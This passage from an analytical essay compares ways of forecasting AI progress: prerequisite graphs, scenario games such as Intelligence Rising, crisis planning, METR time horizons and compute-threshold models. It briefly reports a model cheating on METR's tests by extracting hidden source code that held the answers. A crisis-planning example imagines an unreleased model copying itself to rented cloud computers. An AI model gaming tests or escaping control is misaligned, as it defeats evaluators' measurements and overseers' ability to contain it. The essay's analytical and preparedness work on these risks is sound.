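The model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, is much narrower and follows a single chain. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from FutureSearch to estimate when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. They define this as a system that lets the company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. One of their two methods extends the trend in time horizons, while the other starts from a benchmark and adds up the gaps that remain.

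The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. The median human scored 0.66 after eight hours of work, and the best AI system at the time of the forecast scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic count a score of 1.5 as saturation, which they estimate is about the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and the curve reaches saturation in 2026.

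A system that saturates RE-Bench still falls short of a superhuman coder, because the tasks are short and tidy and come with instant feedback. The forecasters listed seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the pace of progress in 2024. These are their median estimates:

| Gap | What the system can now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Reliably finish coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
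| Engineering complexity | Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all of this 30 times faster, in much greater numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
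| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians does not generally give the median of the total.

The order of the gaps follows from how Lifland and Jurkovic define the milestones. Each milestone repeats the one before it and adds a difficulty, so a system that reaches the fifth has by definition reached the fourth. This avoids the usual argument about whether one skill has to come before another. But it makes the weights harder to estimate, because a system may have crossed most of a gap by the time it reaches the milestone before it.

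Lifland's estimate for feedback loops shows how much judgement this takes. AI systems do better on RE-Bench when they can make several attempts and keep the one with the highest score. He guessed that taking away this advantage would set them back by 1 to 18 months. Real work would still be harder to check than the benchmark's tasks, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, assuming that systems able to handle large coding projects would already have solved most of the problem. He asked the language model o3-mini to combine the ranges and settled on 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic reasoned similarly and reached a median half as long. FutureSearch's median was three times Lifland's. Its forecasters noted that AI agents consulted the automatic score about ten times as often as human experts did, and expected that systems would need to learn to handle the vague and changing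 wishes of many people in an organisation.

These separate estimates show where forecasters disagree, as the arrows in a graph without dates do, and also how much each disagreement matters. Lifland and FutureSearch differ by about 32 months in total, and feedback loops account for 12 of those months. They agree closely about parallel projects and specialization, so further argument about either would do little to bring their dates together.

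Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation assumes that the difficulties of the gaps are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7. Each run draws seven linked random numbers to set how far up its range each gap falls, so if one gap takes unusually long, the others probably do too. *AI 2027*'s gaps come one after another, so correlation affects them differently than it affects joint prerequisites that researchers pursue at the same time. If two successive steps are each equally likely to last one or three years, the expected total is four years whether or not they are correlated. But the chance of the longest total, six years, rises from 25% if they are independent to 50% if they always move together. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* describes the problem as well suited to separate forecasts that are then added up. That is a reasonable way to collect the estimates, but a simulation that also drew them independently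 would make the total look more certain than it is.

The model also has AI systems speed up research as they improve, a feedback effect that a graph without loops can't show. Lifland and Jurkovic expected algorithms to improve 5% to 60% faster at RE-Bench saturation than in 2024. For the point when a superhuman coder arrives, their median estimates were 8.5 times as fast (Lifland) and 5.5 times as fast (Jurkovic). They attributed half of all progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, so the overall pace rises by less. They made the pace depend on how much of the total gap the systems have already crossed, rather than adding an arrow from later milestones back to earlier ones. The simulation also slows the growth of compute from 2029 and subtracts a few weeks or months because companies have better models internally than they have released.

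In April 2025 this gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, so the median is only a small part of his forecast. In May he revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added about eight months without changing the list of gaps. The date therefore depended on how the simulation turned effort into progress as well as on the prerequisites.

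The row for other gaps is an attempt to quantify whatever the forecasters overlooked. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people tend to discover more gaps once AI systems have crossed the original ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced this version.

### Ten steps and a probability of 0.4%

Some forecasters attach probabilities to the steps instead of durations and ask whether all of them will happen by a fixed date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered an essay of this kind in a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the contest's definition as requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and that people are already using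 on a large scale. They listed ten steps and gave each a probability on the condition that the earlier steps succeed:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
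| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI systems don't themselves cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The lowest figure, for running costs, comes from a separate calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and they expect it to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. AI would have to close the rest of the gap by needing far less computation than a brain, which they consider possible but unlikely.

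Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every step had a 90% chance, the product would be only 35%. Critics of such estimates object that the steps aren't independent and that a list of supposedly necessary steps ignores other ways of reaching the same result.

Probabilities can be multiplied even when the events are correlated, because the probability of two events both happening is always the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. But the conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. The probability for robots, for example, should assume a world that already has AI able to learn faster than people and work for less than $25 an hour, and such AI could help design the robots. That assumption is hard to keep in mind, and a forecaster who thinks about the present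 world instead will choose a number that is too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say they did condition their estimates, and that they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today in a world on the way to transformative AGI. Correlation between steps can also lower the product as well as raise it because, as they point out, earlier success can make later steps less likely. Governments would have more reason to regulate AI that threatened people's jobs, and a country that saw a rival pulling ahead might start a war.

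The objection about alternatives is harder to answer, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose AI has to become 10,000 times cheaper to run, and that better chips and better algorithms will each contribute either a tenfold or a thousandfold improvement, with equal and independent chances. A forecaster who requires at least a hundredfold improvement from each gets a probability of 25%. But a thousandfold improvement in one and a tenfold in the other is also enough, so the true probability is 75%.

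Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose steps general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm and technology. Their step for running costs does combine software and hardware. But the list can't easily show trade-offs between steps. Very capable AI might manage with clumsy robots, for instance, while less capable AI would need excellent ones. They do address one possible alternative at length, arguing that AI by 2043 will almost certainly run on conventional electronic chips.

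A dated graph would better handle the steps about wars and other disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that an event pushes AGI past 2043, not the chance that the event occurs. For depressions, they assume a 10% chance of a severe one over 20 years and a 50% chance that it would cause such a delay, which gives the table's 95% chance of no such delay. But a three-year delay, for example, matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived after 2040. A simulation on a dated graph could calculate how much time was left in each run and apply the delay, whereas a forecaster using a list of probabilities has to guess the result.

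Correcting any single step has little effect on the total. The product would rise from 0.4% to 2.5% if running costs were certain to fall far enough, and to about 0.7% if cheap robots were certain. A much higher estimate requires a single cause to make several steps succeed. If the algorithms in the first step were good enough to guarantee fast learning, low running costs and capable robots, and every other number stayed the same, the probability would be about 10%, at the bottom of the judges' range.

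## The case for graphs as a tool for scenario planning

A wrong arrow or weight in a prerequisite graph spoils any date calculated from it. Scenario planners can tolerate more error because they prepare for several possible futures and don't need the graph to predict which one will come. In a review of scenario building in computer science, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) describe its main goal as using narratives to map how a technology might develop and how people might adopt it. Planners can then spot risks and benefits early and look for strategies that lead to the futures they want.

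A prerequisite graph helps planners keep a scenario consistent. Suppose one planner writes that a rival state has automated its weapons research by 2032, and another writes, in the same scenario, that no AI system can keep track of a long task. If they have agreed that the first capability requires the second, one of them has to change the story. The dependency they agreed on may be wrong, but the scenario will be consistent with it, and another team using the same graph can compare its results with theirs. The RAND review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues gives the related advice to use forecasts to structure scenarios.

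Planners who use a graph also have to choose between branches. They can promise progress on language, robotics and cyber defence all at once in a strategy document, but a planner with a graph and ten researchers has to decide which branch those researchers will work on. Planners from different organisations may make conflicting choices. A company may want the branch that leads soonest to a product, while its government wants the one that leads to better cyber defence, and both need the same ten people.

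### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game built around these choices. It began with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, who was inspired by a three-person role-play in 2017 about the future of AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to study AI's future, picks out high-quality role-plays as an important method.

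The game described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) had no technology tree for its first two years. Players chose their own roles and actions, and a facilitator decided what happened. The games covered topics ranging from espionage to religion, but Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox found it difficult to identify patterns in them. They therefore designed a version with fixed roles and a fixed system for AI research, partly so that they could compare games.

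That version has eight players in four teams. China's team has a president and a minister of national defence, the United States' team has a president and a secretary of defense, and Tencent and Alphabet each have a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. In every turn, the players negotiate, then choose public and private actions. Each team divides a limited amount of AI talent between researching new technologies and developing products and capabilities. To find out whether a project succeeds, the players roll one die for each unit of talent assigned to it.

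The technologies form a tree that runs from left to right. The rules make every arrow a hard prerequisite, so players have to make progress on earlier technologies before they unlock later ones. Each product has a card that lists the technology it requires and its effects on the game. The facilitator also tracks "world chaos", a measure of global instability that covers various harmful side effects of AI.

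Besides doing research, each team can take two policy actions of any kind per turn, and it commits to them before it knows what the others have chosen (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*). For instance, a government might regulate a product, or a company might try to hire away a rival's researchers.

### One turn with invented numbers

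The technologies, talent and dice thresholds in this example are invented. Alphabet and Tencent have both unlocked language models, and each has four units of talent.

```
language models ──> long-task planning ──> automated AI research
       │
       └──> office assistant (product)
```

Suppose that a die succeeds on a 5 or a 6. Unlocking a technology takes two successes in the same turn, and developing a product takes one. Alphabet's options are:

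| Talent on long-task planning | Talent on office assistant | Chance of the technology | Chance of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 41% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 11% | 56% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 70% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 80% |

The chief executive wants the office assistant, which would bring in money. The head of the lab wants long-task planning, because nobody can start on automated AI research without it. The American president offers to lend Alphabet a fifth researcher if all five work on planning. That would raise the chance of unlocking planning from 41% to 54%.

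Both companies worry about what automated AI research might do, so they discuss an agreement to put no more than two units each into planning. If they both keep to it, the chance that at least one of them unlocks the technology this turn is 21%. If they both use all four units, it is 65%. But if Alphabet keeps to the agreement and Tencent secretly uses all four units, Tencent has a 41% chance and Alphabet only 11%. Teams can hide their research, so neither company can check whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

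The talks fail. Alphabet turns down the president's offer, puts its own four units into planning and succeeds with rolls of 6, 5, 2 and 1. Tencent puts three units into planning and fails with rolls of 5, 3 and 2, but its fourth unit rolls a 6 and produces the office assistant. In the next turn, Alphabet can start on automated AI research. Tencent has more money but can't start that research, which is a serious problem, and its players have to decide whether to spy, catch up, ask Beijing for help or reopen the talks.

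The players would face the same dilemma if the middle technology were "better memory" instead of long-task planning, so for this purpose mislabeling a node does little harm. Errors in the shape of the tree matter more. If a second route led to automated AI research, Alphabet's lead would be worth less and Tencent would have less reason to panic.

### From a tree to two lanes

As players unlocked more of the tree in the 2020 version, their options grew quickly and could overwhelm them. Some chose at random, some took the first option that looked good enough, and others picked a distant technology and worked towards it. Avin and colleagues attributed this partly to the rules, but they thought real decision-makers might have the same trouble, especially if AI speeds up its own development.

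When the designers adapted the game for online play during the COVID-19 pandemic, they cut the tree to two lanes, each divided into levels. One lane covers language and the modelling of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, research can lead to one of two kinds of "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. These are AGI, which in the game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord, and a broad collection of AI services.

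CSER's two main reasons for the simplifications are that they keep the exercise focused on its objectives and make it easier to evaluate. Time is also short. A standard session lasts about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years, at two years per round, so studying a tree leaves players less time to negotiate. In 2023 the designers added a tree of policies for governing advanced AI.

Two lanes with levels are barely a graph, because players can still choose between lanes but no longer have to work out which of many technologies unlocks which. The designers could discard this much detail and still have a game worth running, which helps the case for inaccurate graphs. It also suggests that much of the game's value comes from scarce talent, secrecy and rival players, which a designer could combine with almost any list of technologies.

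### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. They excluded games that used the policy tree. The game's three senior facilitators separately wrote down what they had learned, then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth author, who had not run any of the games.

A race usually developed between the technology companies, which stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that this danger has worried the developers more over time. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did the difficulty of making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal,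 and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The facilitators also concluded that AI can destabilise societies well before it reaches the highest level of the tree.

The race is the least surprising of these results, because the designers set out to simulate race-like conditions. They made rival governments and companies compete for talent, and the online version gave each team its own victory conditions. A race among the players is therefore weak evidence that real companies will race. The players' responses to the race are more informative. In the 2020 games, cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to reach a good outcome. Players found it easier to agree if they started early or saw a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. Yet in almost all of those games, they kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced technologies,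 even after earlier ones had proved destabilising.

In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This probably made their actions more realistic, but many players were from circles already concerned about AI risk. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the subject, and other groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. None of the in-person games was in China, so the behaviour of the Chinese teams may mostly reflect how people elsewhere imagine Chinese officials.

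The record of the games is also incomplete. The facilitators filled in a standard form after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports on about a quarter, so they had to reconstruct much of the rest from memory.

### Whether players only learn the designers' assumptions

Players may leave a game believing that AI development works the way the tree does. The designers decide which technologies exist and what unlocks them, and the facilitator decides what happens when a player tries something the rules don't cover. In Intelligence Rising, the same people did both jobs and then wrote up the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they steered the stories, both deliberately and unintentionally. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks and regularly discussed their games with each other, so agreement among three facilitators doesn't count as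 three independent observations.

The designers also chose a fast timeline. Avin and colleagues say they did this partly because role-play is good for exploring large changes and partly because a fast timeline makes the game more dramatic. They stress in every debrief that progress may be slower. But CSER says one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. If players think such AI is more likely after watching it arrive in a four-hour game, the game has achieved that purpose without giving them new evidence about the real world.

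The debrief is the main safeguard. Players learn what was hidden from them, discuss what surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Some players also work around the research system during the game by proposing new products or founding new organisations. Players can catch a facilitator's odd ruling on a trade embargo, for example, in these ways, but they are less likely to catch an error in the tree if they know less about AI research than the designers do.

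The best reply to the objection comes from experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, which Avin and colleagues cite, on using role-play to predict what the parties to a conflict will decide. Experts and novices both did very poorly when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in another person's position. People who took on the roles and interacted with each other predicted the actual decisions much more accurately, probably because one person can't think through how several opponents with different goals will react to each other, but a group can act it out.

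This evidence supports only part of what Intelligence Rising does. The experiments tested predictions of decisions in a conflict, which researchers could check against what the real parties did. They give some reason to trust the game on how a government might react when a rival's company pulls ahead, but no reason to think that long-task planning comes before automated AI research, because role-playing cannot settle the order in which capabilities arrive. The players' reactions also depend on the tree, since a government may behave differently if it has another way to catch up.

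Role-play also introduces biases. In studies that Avin and colleagues cite, people given the same information made different forecasts depending on their assigned role, and interpreted their briefing material to suit that role. Avin and colleagues take this as a reason to use larger and more diverse groups. Giving similar groups different trees would test the tree's influence more directly. If companies neglected safety under every tree, the designers could be more confident that their choice of arrows hadn't caused the pattern.

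### Trees that direct research and funding

Some people draw technology trees to decide what to build. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published one for secure multipolar AI, meaning a world in which many AI systems cooperate safely with people and with each other. Its announcement, *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI*, names five goals:

- a cooperative AI ecosystem
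- privacy-preserving collaboration between AI systems
- secure and robust AI
- transparent and verifiable AI
- aligned AI agents, meaning agents that act as people intend

Each goal branches into technical capabilities, then into the problems that hold those capabilities back, and then into possible solutions. The branch for privacy-preserving collaboration, for example, includes secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data. It also includes federated learning, in which they train a shared model without moving their data. One of the open problems on the tree is that AI agents that learn together can become selfish or unstable instead of learning to cooperate. The tree also lists the laboratories, companies and projects working on each part.

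The Foresight Institute built the tree for researchers, funders and policymakers. A newcomer can use it to get an overview of the field, a funder can look up who is working on a capability, and a specialist can find the unsolved problems and ask the tree's chatbot for relevant papers. These are intended uses, and the announcement does not report any grant or project that resulted from the tree.

Many of the graph's arrows show how a goal breaks down into parts, as the arrows in Honeywell's relevance tree did in the 1960s. This is enough to find a problem nobody is working on, but a funder who can pay for only one of two projects also needs to know whether the goal requires both, whether either one is enough, and which has to come first.

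Mistakes also matter more in a funding tree than in a game. Leaving a technology out of Intelligence Rising slightly changes the players' session, but if a funding tree leaves out a promising approach, the people working on it may get less money, which makes the omission harder to notice later. A tree of desirable technologies can also leave out threats to them. One commenter on the announcement asked what would stop somebody from building AGI outside the cooperative system.

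### Working back from a crisis

In *capability-based planning*, planners start with a set of crises and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, long familiar in defence, to AI. The capabilities in the paper are those of governments, such as the ability to cut off an AI product already in use, rather than those of AI systems.

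They argue that governments usually predict the most likely or harmful threats and prepare for those, which works badly when the predictions are poor. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners failed to anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. For AI, they suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers they would need to shut the model down.

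The method has three steps. First, planners collect a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues used four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This gave them nearly 30 scenarios.

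Next, they rate each government capability against each scenario. A capability combines a function with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". The raters ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, a government picks a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability is relevant, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. It could instead count only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis. Neither rule assigns probabilities to the scenarios, although a government that trusted its forecasts could add weights.

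Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and present the results as an illustration. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and irreplaceable. This makes them joint prerequisites for a successful response, so having most of them may be little better than having none.

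The choice of scenarios can bias this method, just as the choice of technologies can bias a game. American planners once used 15 scenarios to list the capabilities they needed for national emergencies. Twelve of them were about terrorism, which skewed the list. Mengesha and colleagues state which features they vary so that others can see what they left out, and they admit that another team would have drawn up a different set. Their scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

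Their method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should start preparing. A prerequisite graph could help with the timing by supplying early milestones to watch. The graph would have to be correct as well as consistent, because officials who watch the wrong milestone will start too late.

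## The case for forecasting from compute and trends without a graph

Many forecasters don't list prerequisites. They measure how capable AI systems are overall, or how much effective compute companies use to train them, and extrapolate the trend. This avoids the risk that officials will watch the wrong milestone, because they don't have to choose any.

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend in capability without knowing which problems remain or the order in which researchers will solve them. Suppose three unsolved problems stand between today's systems and some target, and solving each would add five points to an overall measure of capability. If the measure has been rising by five points a year, the forecaster can predict a 15-point rise in three years, whichever of the six possible orders researchers follow. Drawing a prerequisite graph requires ruling out some of those orders, and the forecaster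 may rule out the wrong ones.

Overall measures also tend to move more steadily than their parts. When one line of research stalls, companies can move people and computers to another, and a good year in mathematics can make up for a poor one in robotics. Estimates for named obstacles vary much more. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch each estimated how long it would take to close the same seven gaps before a superhuman coder, and the longest total was more than twice the shortest.

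### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes that praise and disputes it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

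p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^b]

where t is the human time and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b), which is 4 if b is 1.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a gap of about two doublings between its 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about four hours. METR finds very similar growth at both levels, so a forecaster who needs 80% reliability can use the same trend and add the time two doublings take. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite, but on tasks of about that length it always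 succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

These are the 50% horizons that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists for four models, next to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure from Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126.2 |
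| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155.0 |

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line. METR's fit as of October 2026, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives a shorter doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

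The time until the horizon reaches some target length is then

time = doubling time × log₂ (target ÷ current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At 129 days per doubling, that takes about 14 months, or 12 to 18 months across the interval. If METR has overestimated the current horizon by a factor of four, the target date is only eight or nine months later. This tolerance for error is an advantage over a graph, in which one missing node can delay the target indefinitely.

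A mistake about the pace matters more. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The seven-month trend implied roughly 18 hours by the end of the year, and a 129-day trend would have implied about 43. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released that February, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

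### Where the measurements run out

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR can only find a model's limit if the model fails some tasks, and the suite has too few hard ones. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. Cotra adds that METR has had to guess human completion times more often for long tasks than for short ones. The apparent speed-up in early 2026 could therefore be partly noise.

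Adding more tasks won't solve the problem of models cheating on them. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

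METR revised the suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

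### The capabilities index

Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks in the ECI. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans nearly half a year of progress, so the index is better for following the field than for ranking models released within weeks of each other. The pace is also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated it at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

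The trend has already sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024. Extending the earlier index trend from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 in April 2024 would have predicted a score of about 145 by June 2026. The best models passed that score 14 months earlier.

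The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models gained only about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. They improved faster towards the end of that period, so reasoning may not explain the whole change. Still, the timing suggests that a smooth overall trend can depend on someone finding a particular new method in time.

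### Thresholds instead of arrows

Threshold models start from effective compute and ask which tasks it is enough to automate. Take three tasks that make up all the work in a small economy, with invented numbers:

| Task | Share of work | Effective compute needed, as a multiple of today's | Date at tenfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 50% | 10 | Year 1 |
| Fixing software | 30% | 100 | Year 2 |
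| Designing experiments | 20% | 10,000 | Year 4 |

The share of work AI can do at any time is the sum of the shares of the tasks whose thresholds effective compute has passed. It is 50% in year 1, 80% in year 2 and 100% in year 4.

The threshold model puts the tasks in order without making any of them a prerequisite for another. If fixing software turned out to need 100,000 times today's effective compute, its date would move to year 5, but AI would still learn to design experiments in year 4. In a graph where fixing software is a hard prerequisite for designing experiments, both dates would move to year 5. A threshold model is a weighted list in which every capability has the same single prerequisite, effective compute.

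Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) applies this idea to all the cognitive work in the economy. The user of its model chooses how much effective compute is needed to train AI that could do all of that work, and how much less is needed for the easiest 20%, measured by economic value. The gap between the two largely determines how long the takeoff from 20% to 100% lasts. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a hundredfold gap would take two years to close and a millionfold gap would take six. Davidson's median was about three years, because he expected automation to speed up the growth of effective compute during the takeoff.

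GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, also ties automation to effective compute. It adds investors who decide how much to spend on chips and research based on the returns they expect from automation. In both models, automated AI research can bring later thresholds sooner. METR concluded in November 2026 that such research had already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

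### What replaces the prerequisites

Davidson's model and GATE don't require knowing how one skill leads to another, but they do require knowing how the thresholds are spread out. Nobody has observed the thresholds for tasks that AI can't yet do, so a wrong guess about the spread has much the same effect as a wrong weight in a graph. The guess can also be harder to correct, because experts can more easily debate whether experiments require good memory than whether two thresholds are four or six orders of magnitude apart.

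People who extend a trend assume that the tasks used to measure it will keep representing the work they care about. Witkin points out that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. METR says much the same, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

Agents' scores on a test can depend heavily on its mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. On a test made up of four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth this kind of coding, the agents would score 68%. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would score 36%.

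Naam compares the trend with work inside AI companies. He calculates a horizon at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's times come from people new to a task. Experts who know the project can be up to ten times faster, but that doesn't explain all the difference.

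A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of five doublings, or about 21 months at METR's recent pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth, at very different levels, in other fields, including tasks in self-driving and computer use. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections did. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's own figures show rapid improvement on longer tasks. Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

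### The reply from the graph side

A trend line doesn't show which capability comes next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores, but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. A forecast that AI will gain 14 points does little to help a regulator prepare for a particular dangerous capability.

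An average can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose an index averages ten skills, each scored from 0 to 100. If nine reach 100 and the tenth stays at 0, the index is 90, but AI still can't do a job that requires all ten. Averaging treats skills as substitutes, but joint prerequisites can't replace each other. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. A bottleneck may explain this result, but the models may instead have been slightly too weak at everything.

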